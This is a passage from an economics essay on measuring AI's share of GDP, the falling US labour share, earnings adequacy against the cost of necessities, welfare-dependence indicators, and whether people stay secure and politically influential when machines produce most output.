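A product's share of GDP is its price times the quantity sold, divided by GDP. AI's share rose in 2024 and 2025 because use grew faster than prices fell. If use had grown tenfold in a year while prices fell 16-fold, spending on AI services would have dropped by more than a third.

Semiconductors came close to this for decades. Each generation of chips was so much cheaper for the same performance that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest while chips spread into cars, telephones and hospital equipment. Korinek and McKelvey cite research showing that official price indices understated how fast chip prices fell, so the national accounts also left out part of the growth in real output. They compare the AI island to a country whose exports grow quickly but sell for less and less abroad, so that the mainland gets most of the benefit through cheaper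 services.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the smaller example of a simple will. Its price fell from $400 to $150 over about thirty years as technology improved, and AI lowers it to about $0.50. Suppose the people of a town buy 1,000 simple wills a year. They used to pay lawyers $150,000 and now pay an AI company $500. Machines have gone from drafting none of the wills to all of them, but each customer would have to buy 300 wills to keep spending at its old level.

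Legal work can't be counted in standard units the way screws can, so statisticians estimate its volume by dividing lawyers' receipts by an index of their fees. Once lawyers no longer handle simple documents, their receipts fall, but their average fee rises because only the hard cases remain. The higher average looks like a price increase, so the statistics may show a slump in legal services even though people have as many wills as before.

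Korinek and McKelvey think AI may eventually depart from the pattern of semiconductors. Earlier technologies made workers more productive, but people still had to use them, which limited how much they could add to the economy. AI could replace labour itself. Buyers would then compare its price with a human wage rather than with the price of last year's model, prices might stop falling, and growth in AI's capacity would pass more directly into GDP. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that AI distorts headline GDP much today. They accept earlier research on the internet age, which found that GDP did miss some output, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity.

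The example of the will casts doubt on the part of this argument about prices. The machine replaces the lawyer completely, yet the price still falls to fifty cents, because competing sellers cannot charge much more than the computing costs. AI's price would stay near the human wage only if computing were scarce or a few companies controlled it. This is possible, and Korinek and McKelvey mention that computing prices have been rising. But if the market for AI is competitive enough, AI could take over a great deal of human work and still have a small share of GDP.

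### Work that leaves no price

Many chatbots are free, so their use doesn't appear as a sale in official statistics. Korinek and McKelvey's method partly avoids this problem because it starts from computing and counts free answers the same way as paid ones. It values each answer at its computing cost plus the markup, regardless of how much it helped the user. The 0.8% figure is slightly inconsistent as a result, because AI GDP includes free answers that official GDP leaves out.

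Unpaid work at home is a much larger and older gap. In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid proposed counting household work as productive if the household could pay someone else to do it. The accounts still exclude most of it, although SemiAnalysis cites an official British estimate that household production is worth 63% of measured GDP. When a parent uses a chatbot to plan meals or help with homework, GDP includes only the subscription, if there is one. If someone uses one to fill in a tax return instead of paying an accountant, GDP falls by nearly the accountant's whole fee. Uses like these are probably common, since many conversations on Claude's website are personal.

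AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. SemiAnalysis describes literature reviews whose cost drops from $2,000 to $2, after which people commission one before every project. Valuing each review at $2,000 would be too high, because the customers had already declined to pay that, while valuing it at $2 would leave out whatever it was worth to them beyond the price. The actual value is somewhere in between, and sales records don't show where. The $31.2 trillion figure has the same fault as the $2,000 valuation, on a national scale.

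When a company replaces an outside supplier with AI, GDP does not necessarily fall by the amount the company saves. SemiAnalysis imagines a company that stops buying a $10,000 personnel service and does the job itself with $10 of AI computing, and concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. Suppose the supplier bought no inputs, so it loses $10,000 of value added. The company's value added rises by $9,990, because it spends that much less on inputs, and the AI company adds the other $10. GDP falls only if the company passes the saving on in lower prices, or if the customer was a household, as with the will. Whether or not GDP falls, AI's share includes only $10 of output for work that used to cost $10,000, and the rest appears as someone else's profit or savings.

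No reliable total exists for all this unrecorded work. SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could substantially assist or take over. People still do most of those tasks, so the figure is not a total of the work AI already does.

### What a rise in the share would say about people

If AI GDP rises from 0.8% to 5% of US GDP, buyers must be spending a larger share of their money on AI, and a larger share of the country's income must be going to the owners of the chips, data centres and models. A finance ministry would need this figure to estimate how much a tax on AI would raise.

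The rise would be much weaker evidence of whether people can still earn a living. It could happen because firms had replaced their staff, or had kept them and bought work that nobody did before. A shortage of chips could also cause it. If the rental price of computing rose by half and nothing else changed, AI's share would go from 0.8% to about 1.3% without any machine doing more work. Korinek and McKelvey's current method would not show this increase, because it holds the rental price of each type of chip constant over time.

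AI GDP also would not show how well people could manage without AI. Two clinics that pay the same for their software add the same amount to AI GDP, even if only one of them has a good substitute. If competition halved the price, both clinics would add less to AI GDP but still depend on the software as much as before.

A low or falling share isn't reassuring either. In the town with the fifty-cent wills, AI's share of output is close to zero, but the lawyers no longer write wills and may eventually forget how.

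## Does labour's share of income show whether people can live by their work?

Labour's share of income is a more familiar statistic than AI GDP and seems to bear more directly on whether people can live by their work, but a record low is not by itself evidence that they no longer can. In the United States the share is at its lowest since the main series began in 1947, yet average hourly pay rose slightly faster than prices over the past year.

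### Two American figures and an international one

The labour share is pay for work divided by the value of output. The best-known US figures appear in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They cover nonfarm businesses, which accounted for about 76% of GDP in 2025. Pay includes wages and employers' contributions to benefit plans.

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour's share was 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.8%. In November, its first estimate for the third quarter was 53.0%, which it described as the lowest in the series despite the lower figure it had published in September. A revision of the national accounts on 30 September had changed the earlier figures, and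 the bureau's indexes of labour costs and prices imply that the revised second-quarter share was about 53.4%. In December, the bureau lowered its third-quarter estimate to 52.7%.

The first-quarter figure was also revised, from the 54.1% that Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) originally reported. A revision may therefore erase a quarterly change of half a point, but it won't erase the fall of more than 13 points since 1960.

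A second figure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Gross domestic income adds up everything people and firms earn from production, and in theory equals GDP. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The two figures differ because they cover different people and different parts of the economy.

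| | Bureau of Labor Statistics share | Compensation in gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Pay of the self-employed | Included, as an estimate | Left out |
| Government and non-profit organisations | Left out | Included |
| Owner-occupied housing | Left out | Included |
| Farms | Left out | Included |

Some of these differences have opposite effects on labour's share. Including government raises it, because governments rarely sell what they produce, so statisticians value that output mostly at cost, and much of the cost is pay. Including owner-occupied housing lowers it, because statisticians count the rent homeowners would otherwise pay as income, and hardly any work goes into producing that income.

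The labour share has fallen less in other rich countries. The McKinsey Global Institute found that it fell from around 54% in 1980 to 50.5% in 2014 across 35 advanced economies. Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, also found a significant decline since the early 1980s in the large majority of countries and industries.

### How much of the fall comes from the accounting?

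Statisticians have to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income, such as a family farmer's, is pay for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that business owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If plumbing employees make $40 an hour and a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours, the bureau counts $80,000 as pay for work. If the plumber's business made $100,000, the remaining $20,000 is capital income. If it made $70,000, its capital income is minus $10,000.

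Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* reports that the economists Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin attributed a third of the apparent decline in the headline US series to this method. Dividing employees' compensation by GDP avoids the guess, but the Cato Institute criticises that ratio for leaving out the work of the self-employed. If a self-employed plumber takes a job at a firm for the same money, the ratio rises even though nobody's work or pay has changed.

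The labour share also depends on how statisticians treat research and software. Suppose an economy's firms record $95 of value added and pay $60 in wages, including $5 to programmers who write software for the firms' own use. If statisticians treat the programmers' work as a running cost, the labour share is 60 ÷ 95, or 63%. If they treat the software as an investment, as national accounts now do, its $5 value raises value added to $100, and the share is 60%. The gap widens as firms spend more on such work, so part of a long decline in the labour share can come from this accounting rule.

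Housing matters mainly for figures that cover the whole economy. If labour receives 60% of everything except housing, and housing grows from 10% to 13% of output, the overall share falls from 54.0% to 52.2% even though every employer divides its income as before. Housing cannot explain much of the change in the bureau's series, which leaves out homes that people own and live in. Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019) reports that Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon found no general decline in their sample of advanced economies after correcting for housing, self-employment and the choice of start and end dates. The United States after 2000 was an exception, which they called a puzzle. The evidence for a worldwide fall is therefore weaker than the evidence for an American one.

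Depreciation is the value that machines, buildings and software lose through wear and age. Firms have to replace that value before anyone can spend the rest of output, so some economists prefer to subtract it before calculating labour's share. If wages fall from $64 to $57 of every $100 of output while depreciation rises from $12 to $16, labour's gross share drops by 7 points. Its net share, measured after depreciation, drops by about 5 points, from 73% (64 ÷ 88) to 68% (57 ÷ 84). A World Economic Forum article (2015) describes this pattern in US data, where an analysis by the economist Benjamin Bridgman showed that subtracting rising depreciation made the decline in labour's share smaller but did not eliminate it.

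The dispute over market power is about who gets the income that doesn't go to workers. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) estimates the cost of capital by multiplying the value of the capital stock by the return that investors require. It finds that a large increase in pure profits, meaning income beyond what it takes to pay for both workers and capital, offset the fall in labour's share, rather than higher capital costs. The result depends on the required return, which nobody observes directly, and on how completely the accounts record assets such as software and brands. If Barkai is right, crediting machines with all income except wages overstates their contribution by a large and growing amount.

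None of these corrections eliminates the American decline. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, concluded in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjustment (quoted in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

### What caused it, and when

The timing rules out current AI as the main cause of the fall in labour's share. Conversable Economist (2024) reports that the US share also dipped in the early 1980s and early 1990s but recovered each time. It did not recover from the drop of the early 2000s and settled near 57% of output, down from about 64%. Popular Information (2026) gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, and the bureau's indexes imply roughly 56.5% for 2017. About two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened by 2017, five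 years before ChatGPT's release.

The latest part of the decline is harder to attribute. Barr said the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, and Scheid (2026) attributes at least part of the low share to AI adoption. AI companies' income may have played a small role. AI GDP grew from 0.35% to 0.8% of US GDP between 2024 and 2025, and almost all of it went to owners. This extra income would lower labour's share of GDP by about a quarter of a percentage point if it added to GDP without displacing other income, or by nearly half a point if it all came out of wages. In the bureau's series, which has a narrower denominator, the share fell by about 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

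But prices also had a large effect in 2026. In the second quarter, the prices that businesses received rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while their labour costs per unit of output rose by less than 2%. Wages take time to catch up with a burst of inflation, and until they do, the labour share falls, even without automation. *Fed's Barr* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Barr sees "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, but also signs that it is substituting for younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

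Barr listed three explanations from the research for the longer decline: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power for workers. Karabarbounis and Neiman make the best-known case for the technology explanation. They estimate that cheaper investment goods, which economists often link to computers, explain roughly half of the global decline.

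Their argument holds only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is above one. Suppose firms spend $60 on labour and $40 on machines, and machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms buy so many more machines that their spending on machines rises relative to wages, and labour's share falls from 60% to about 58.7%. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms buy only a few more, and labour's share rises to about 61.3%. Economists still disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Computers also became cheaper everywhere, so if Cette, Koehl and Philippon are right that labour's share did not generally decline in most advanced economies, cheaper machines alone probably don't explain the American decline.

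The rise in pure profits that Barkai found fits better with weaker competition. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technology, globalisation and market concentration all lower labour's share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power, which they measure by what it costs a worker to lose a job. This is what Emerson calls dependence. On this account, an employer's credible threat to install a machine can lower wages even if the machine is never installed.

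These explanations overlap, and no study has settled how much each one contributes. Aum and Shin (2020), in *Why Is the Labor Share Declining?*, point out that the subject made headlines only after the financial crisis of 2007–09, several years into the decline. The disagreement matters for measuring dependence on machines because the same fall in the labour share could come from automation, a wave of mergers or weaker trade unions, and only automation involves more work by machines.

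### How pay can double while the share halves

Whatever the cause, a lower share does not have to mean lower pay. Average pay is total pay divided by the number of workers. Multiplying and dividing by output gives

pay per worker = (total pay ÷ output) × (output ÷ workers) = labour share × output per worker.

Suppose each worker produces 100 units of output and the labour share is 60%, so average pay is 60 units. If automation then raises output per worker to 400 while the share falls to 30%, average pay doubles to 120. When the labour share halves, average pay still rises if output per worker more than doubles.

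The same has happened in the United States since 2017, on a much smaller scale. The table uses the bureau's November figures.

| 2017 = 100 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | 121.9 |
| Labour share | 93.7 |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for the prices businesses charge | 114.3 |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices | 110.8 |

The first two rows multiply to give the third, apart from rounding. If the share had stayed at its 2017 level, hourly pay by that measure would have risen by about 22% instead of 14%. The last row is lower still because consumer prices as a whole rose faster than the prices of what businesses sell. Households buy a different mix of things, and rent and imports, for example, count for more in their budgets than in business output.

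So labour's share fell while pay rose, although pay rose more slowly than productivity. The same was true over the year to the first quarter of 2026, when the share hit a record low and Indeed Hiring Lab found real hourly pay up 1.4%. In the second quarter, according to the figures available in September, the share hit another record low and real pay was 0.1% lower than a year earlier. In the third quarter, real pay was 0.7% higher than a year earlier, according to the bureau's December release.

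In simulations of an automating economy, Tritsaris (2025), *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, finds that wages and labour shares are "not mechanically linked" and that different policies can influence each of them. The simulations are not a forecast, but they illustrate how, under the formula, pay can rise while labour's share falls, or the reverse, if output per worker changes enough to make up the difference.

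All these figures are averages, which can rise even when most people lose income. Suppose nine workers each earn $50,000 and one earns $150,000. If the nine drop to $45,000 and the other rises to $255,000, average pay rises by 10% although nine out of ten workers have had a 10% pay cut. The labour share could well rise too, because total pay has gone up and statisticians count a star AI researcher's salary as labour income just as they count a cleaner's.

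### A steady share can hide hardship

The opposite error is more dangerous for anyone using labour's share as a warning sign. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people each support only themselves and need 50 units of goods a year. At first they all work, each produces 100 units a year, and labour's share is 60%.

| | Labour share | Pay per worker | Cost of necessities | People who can live by their work |
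|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Output per worker quadruples and the share halves | 30% | 120 | 50 | 100 |
| Necessities become 50% dearer | 60% | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| Half the workers lose their jobs and output stays the same | 60% | 120 | 50 | 50 |

In the third row, nobody can live on their pay, perhaps because of a housing shortage, even though the labour share has not changed. In the last row, the 50 people who still have jobs produce as much as 100 did before and receive the same total pay, so the labour share is again 60%. Average pay per worker has doubled, but half the population earns nothing. The labour share falls only in the second row, where everyone can live comfortably by their work.

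The last row is an extreme version of what many people fear from AI. It would also be hard to spot in average hourly pay, because when firms dismiss their lowest-paid staff first, the average goes up even if nobody who remains gets a rise.

### Earnings against the cost of necessities

A better test compares what people earn with what they need to buy:

earnings adequacy = earnings from work ÷ cost of a basket of necessities.

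A household with a ratio of 1 or more is self-sufficient in income. The basket has to be specific, because the same wage can be enough in one town and far too little in another. In the United States, the Self-Sufficiency Standard, which the researcher Diana Pearce devised in the 1990s, adds up the local cost of housing, child care, food, transport, health care and taxes for each type of family. It assumes no help from the government, relatives or friends. Living-wage budgets, such as those from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work similarly. The official poverty line, by contrast, is the same in Manhattan as in rural Mississippi.

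Suppose a parent with a three-year-old faces these monthly costs.

| | $ a month |
|---|---|
| Rent | 1,500 |
| Child care | 1,200 |
| Food | 600 |
| Health care | 500 |
| Transport | 400 |
| Other necessities | 420 |
| Taxes, after credits | 780 |
| Total | 5,400 |

Full-time work is about 176 hours a month, so this parent needs to earn almost $31 an hour. At $25 an hour, the monthly pay is $4,400 and the ratio is 0.81. When the child starts school and child care drops to $500, the required wage falls to about $27 and the ratio rises to 0.94, with no change in the parent's job. Two parents would share one rent, but both would need to work. A national labour share cannot show these differences between households.

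The bureau's figures on real pay are a rough version of the same comparison. Between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, average hourly pay rose by about 52% and consumer prices by about 37%, so an hour's average pay bought more of the average basket. But a low-income family earns less than the average wage and spends a larger share of its budget on rent and child care than the average household. A real-pay index also starts at 100 whatever pay was in 2017, so it can show that people are better off than they were then, but not whether they had enough to begin with.

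In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, 31% of respondents in 2025 lacked the cash to cover an emergency expense of $500 or more. This measures savings rather than earnings, and some of those respondents were presumably retired or studying, so it is not the share of workers who earn too little to live on. It does mean that a large minority could not go long without pay.

A national measure would have to include people without work to detect that half the workers had lost their jobs. One such measure is the percentage of working-age adults whose household earnings, excluding benefits and investment income, cover the basket. In the imaginary economy, this percentage falls from 100% to 50% when half the workers lose their jobs, while the labour share stays at 60%. The percentage stays at 100% when the labour share halves and pay doubles.

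People can disagree about what belongs in the basket. Thirty years ago few people considered internet access a necessity, but today it is hard to apply for a job without it. If a city pays for child care out of taxes, the required wage drops and more parents count as self-sufficient, although someone else is covering part of their costs. AI will complicate the choice further because it can cut the price of drafting a will to fifty cents much more easily than it can lower rent.

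Earnings adequacy also measures self-sufficiency only in terms of income. A programmer who approves whatever an AI service produces may earn three times the cost of necessities and lose all of that income the day the service stops.

### What the labour share is still good for

The labour share does measure how workers' claims on output compare with owners'. In the example where pay doubles from 60 to 120, owners' income per worker rises sevenfold, from 40 to 280. Workers can buy twice as many manufactured goods, but they may lose out to owners when bidding for things in fixed supply. If owners want more land near the city, they can outbid everyone else, and rents could then rise faster than wages. A falling share can therefore make necessities more expensive later, even if it does no harm at first. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about relative influence also applies here, because money pays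 for lobbying and newspapers too.

Governments have a more practical reason to watch labour's share, since many of them tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. With a labour share of 60%, it collects $24 from every $100 of income. With a share of 50%, it collects $22.50, about 6% less from the same output. Unless the government taxed capital more, it would lose this revenue just when more people might need public support.

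The share is less reliable as a sign of bargaining power. If workers become less able to push for higher pay, their share will probably fall, as Cauvel and Pacitti argue it has. But it can also rise when workers are weak. In a recession, a firm's sales might drop from $100 to $90 while its wage bill falls only from $60 to $57, because it keeps some staff on in the hope that sales will recover. Labour's share of sales would then rise from 60% to about 63%, even though the recession had left employees in a weaker position to ask for higher pay.

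## Are people self-sufficient when they live on income from machines?

People can buy necessities with money they didn't earn by working. If machines do more of the production, more people may live on income from machines, either as owners or because a government taxes the owners and passes the money on. How secure these people are depends largely on who could cut off their income.

### Three households with the same budget

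Suppose a highly automated company has value added of $180,000 a year. It pays its only employee $60,000 and makes a profit of $120,000. The government takes half the profit in tax and gives it to a household with no other income. The other $60,000 goes to a household that owns the company's shares. All three households spend $60,000 a year on the same things.

If profit counts as the machines' contribution, their share of output is 67%. That share would be the same if the government abolished the tax and the shareholder kept all the profit, or if it taxed away all the profit and the shareholder got nothing, although the households would be in very different positions.

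| Household lives on | Who could end the income | What that would cost them | What the household could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer | The employee's work, until a person or machine replaces it | Look for another job or claim benefits |
| Shares | A competitor that ruins the company, or a government that seizes it | Little for the competitor; lawsuits and lost investment for the government | Sell the shares, if they are still worth anything |
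| Public payments | The legislature | Votes, and perhaps protests | Look for work or ask relatives for help |

A fund that holds hundreds of companies protects shareholders against one company's failure, but not against a fall in the whole market. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. If the AI rally ended and the market fell, shareholders would therefore lose a larger share of their wealth than usual.

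Public payments can shrink without anyone voting to cut them. The US federal grant that pays for cash aid to poor families does not rise with inflation, so its real value has fallen over time. Recipients also have less to fall back on, because several American programmes accept only people with few assets. A household saving to become independent could lose its benefits before it had saved enough.

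### The American measure of welfare dependence

Since 1994, US law has required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to report every year on "welfare dependence". HHS counts people as dependent if more than half of their family's income in a year comes from three programmes: cash aid for poor families with children (TANF), food assistance (SNAP), and payments to poor people who are elderly or disabled (SSI). According to HHS's *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors* (2026), 3.7% of the population, or 12.2 million people, were dependent in 2023. The rate was 3.9% in 2022 and 5.3% in 2010. In 2023, 20.9% of the population lived in households that received something from these programmes.

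The first annual report, HHS (1997), called the 50% threshold "essentially arbitrary". In 1993, 4.8% of people were above it. The figure would have been 7.5% with a 25% threshold and 3.4% with a 75% threshold.

The choice of which programmes to count matters just as much. HHS's *Indicators of Welfare Dependence* (2007) gives a rate of 3.7% for 2004, which drops to 2.0% without SSI. The indicator also leaves out public health insurance. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), the value of this insurance to the poorest fifth of households rose from 9% of their income from work, assets and social insurance in 1979 to 48% in 2022. Suppose a family earns $12,000 and receives $8,000 in food assistance and $10,000 worth of health insurance. HHS would put its dependence at 40%, below the threshold, but counting the insurance would raise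 it to 60%.

The indicator can also fall when families become poorer. A family that earns $9,000 and receives $10,000 in benefits gets 53% of its income from welfare. If the government cuts the benefits to $8,000, the figure drops to 47% and the family is no longer "dependent", but it is $2,000 poorer. The advisory board that proposed the definition foresaw this problem and asked HHS to publish poverty rates alongside the indicator. Some of the decline since 2010 may have come from aid reaching a smaller share of the people who qualify. The share of eligible people who received TANF fell from 33.9% in 2011 to 22.1% in 2023.

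The indicator would be of little use in an economy that ran on machines. It counts someone who lives entirely on dividends as having zero dependence. It does the same for a retired person who lives on Social Security, the main public pension, because Social Security is not one of the three programmes it covers. If Congress created a new payment for everyone who lost their job to AI, millions could live on it without raising the official rate.

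### Accounts that follow the money by age

National Transfer Accounts cover all sources of income. The United Nations' *National Inclusion Accounts Manual* (2026) explains how researchers in more than 100 countries estimate what people of each age consume and what they earn from work. The gap between the two is the life cycle deficit, and other sources have to fill it:

consumption − labour income = net private transfers + net public transfers + (asset income − saving).

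Private transfers come mostly from relatives. Public transfers include schooling, health care and pensions, minus the taxes people pay. Either kind is negative for people who give more than they receive.

The Asia Business Daily's *South Koreans Reach Peak Surplus at Age 45* reports that in 2023 the average South Korean consumed more than they earned until the age of 27 and again from 61. The deficit peaked at 44.18 million won at age 16. In Malaysia's accounts for 2022, the surplus of earnings over consumption starts at 29 and lasts about 26 years, according to Malay Mail (2026). *Intergenerational transfers and the demographic challenge* (Almunia and García-Guzmán, 2026) estimates that in Spain in 2024, the average person at around 50 paid the state about €11,000 a year more than they received, while the average person at 70 received about €16,000 more than they paid.

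People therefore normally live on what others produce for about half their lives. About half of GDP passes from the person who first receives it to someone of a different age. The source of this support varies by region. In 2000, private transfers made up 41% of the total in a group of Western industrial countries and 76% in Southeast Asia.

Automation could make working-age people look more like children and pensioners in these accounts. The table shows how this might happen to an average 45-year-old.

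| $ a year | Lives by work | Lives on assets | Lives on public payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Labour income | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Life cycle deficit | −20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Net private transfers | −8,000 | −8,000 | −8,000 |
| Net public transfers | −12,000 | −12,000 | 38,000 |
| Asset income minus saving | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |

The last two columns could describe economies with the same machine share of output and the same labour share. The accounts distinguish these economies by recording whether dividends or government payments replace the missing wages, which makes the accounts more useful here than the HHS indicator.

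Their main weakness is that they can hide large differences between people, just as figures for average pay can. All the asset income in the table could belong to one 45-year-old in ten. The United Nations manual describes how to split the accounts by education, income or type of family, but it warns that surveys may miss much of the income and wealth at the very top. Researchers also have to estimate many transfers within families, because nobody records them.

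### Who owns the machines?

CBS News reports that the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of the country's household wealth in the third quarter of 2025. That was about $55 trillion, roughly as much as the bottom 90% held. These figures imply total wealth of about $174 trillion, or an average of $1.3 million for each of about 134 million households. At a return of 4%, a household with that much could draw $52,000 a year without working. The average for the bottom 90% is only about $460,000, which would bring in $18,000 a year. Much of that wealth is in homes, which save their owners rent but don't provide cash income.

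Company shares are distributed even more unequally. According to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1% of these assets in the first quarter of 2026, and the next 40% held 11.6%, down from 21.2% in the third quarter of 2002. The richest tenth held the remaining 87%, approximately. The Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, so these figures somewhat understate what the middle class owns.

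An investing guide on the website of KBEW 98 Country, a radio station, cites an April 2026 Gallup survey in which 58% of American adults said they owned stock. But the median holding among families that owned any was $52,000 in 2022, and 4% of that is $2,080 a year. The Congressional Budget Office finds that labour income makes up most of the average household's income in every fifth of the income distribution, including the highest. If wages disappeared and ownership stayed as it is, most Americans would need public payments.

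### Rich people in a much richer economy

Even households with plenty of income could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people may become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people spend $80 of every $100 today. If total spending later grows to $1,600 and people spend $160, they can buy twice as much at the same prices, but their share has fallen from 80% to 10%. The rest of the spending might pay for computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends.

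Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet basic needs, could happen if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or if companies stopped making goods for them because they account for so little of sales. Entertainment could remain cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

Rising prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose $20 of people's original $80 pays for things that need a lot of land and energy. If the price of those things rises 16-fold, in line with total spending, the same quantity costs $320, twice what people now have. Prices would probably not rise that far, because people can build taller housing and more power plants, and data centres need little farmland. Governments could also reserve land and energy for human use, if they still had a reason to.

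### Would governments still need their citizens?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep that reason. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, governments paid for schools because they needed an educated workforce to compete economically. If most revenue came from taxes on AI profits, ordinary people's skills and cooperation would matter less to the state. They compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the public.

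On this view, public payments solve one problem but create another. In Emerson's terms, citizens become more dependent on the state while the state becomes less dependent on them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use by the token, therefore concludes that governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

The opposing view is that people can be secure without being needed if others would lose by violating their legal rights. Courts can protect property, a broad fund can give everyone a claim on profits, and voters can remove a government that cuts their payments. Pensioners are good evidence for this. Most of them are no longer needed for production, yet in many countries net transfers now go to the old rather than to children. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Poor American families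 with children have done much worse. The share of the population receiving TANF fell from 4.0% in 1997 to 0.8% in 2024, although some of those families left because they found work. Payments are probably safer when most voters expect to receive them. But pensions still come largely from taxes on people who work, so they don't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

Oil states come closer to that situation, and political scientists disagree about whether oil makes them less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other long-standing differences between countries. They followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource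 wealth to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of AI profits on democracy would depend on how much of those profits went directly to governments.

People can live comfortably and still be politically weak, as in Kuwait. Foreigners do most of the work there, while oil money pays for citizens' government jobs and generous benefits. When the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution in May 2024, citizens kept their standard of living but lost their main formal means of defending it.

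Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and its oil fund was worth around $2 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. This suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive large unearned revenue. Yet most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay taxes, so their government still depends on their work and taxes. They also own no individual shares in the fund, and parliament decides how to spend its returns.

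Alaska pays part of its oil fund's earnings directly to residents. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017, because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the annual payment. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but in most years since then the legislature has paid less than the old formula would have given.

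Alaskans might be more secure if each owned a share of the Alaska Permanent Fund, since the state would then have to seize property to reduce their payments, rather than just cut its budget. But they could also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because they needed cash immediately, and within a few years a small group of investors controlled much of the country's industry.

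## Does a larger machine share mean a larger loss if the machines stop?

Dividends and public payments can support people who no longer work, but only while the machines keep running. If the machines stopped, everyone would have to live on what people could produce by themselves. Other things being equal, the loss would be larger where machines had produced a larger share of output, but some machines are much easier to replace than others. Even in a very simple model, an economy whose machines produce 10% of output can lose more than one whose machines produce 50%.

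### A rule for small shocks

When a disruption is small, its effect on GDP depends only on the size of the industry it hits. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, worked out how productivity changes in single industries add up across an economy:

percentage change in GDP ≈ (the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the industry's productivity.

Productivity here means how much the industry produces from the same inputs. Suppose electricity sales equal 4% of GDP, and power stations produce 1% less from the same fuel, staff and equipment. GDP then falls by 4% × 1% = 0.04%.

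Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. In a competitive economy, every buyer uses electricity until the last unit is worth just what it costs, so a small shortfall does about the same damage whichever factories lose power. Losing 1% of the electricity therefore does about as much damage as it would cost to replace, which is about 1% of what buyers already spend on electricity.

The weights are based on sales rather than value added, so they can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a country produces only bread. Its mills sell $40 of flour to its bakeries, which sell $100 of bread. If mills and bakeries both become 1% more productive, the country gets 0.4% + 1% = 1.4% more bread, because the bakeries have more flour and make more bread from each sack.

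On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, US AI output in 2025 was $274 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP, before subtracting electricity and labour. Hulten's theorem implies that a 10% fall in AI's productivity would have reduced GDP by about 0.09%.

Hulten assumed competitive markets and constant returns to scale. *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics* (Baqaee, 2021) explains why his rule fails when firms have market power. When payments don't match marginal products, moving workers or materials from one firm to another can raise or lower GDP by itself.

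### Walmart and the electricity supply

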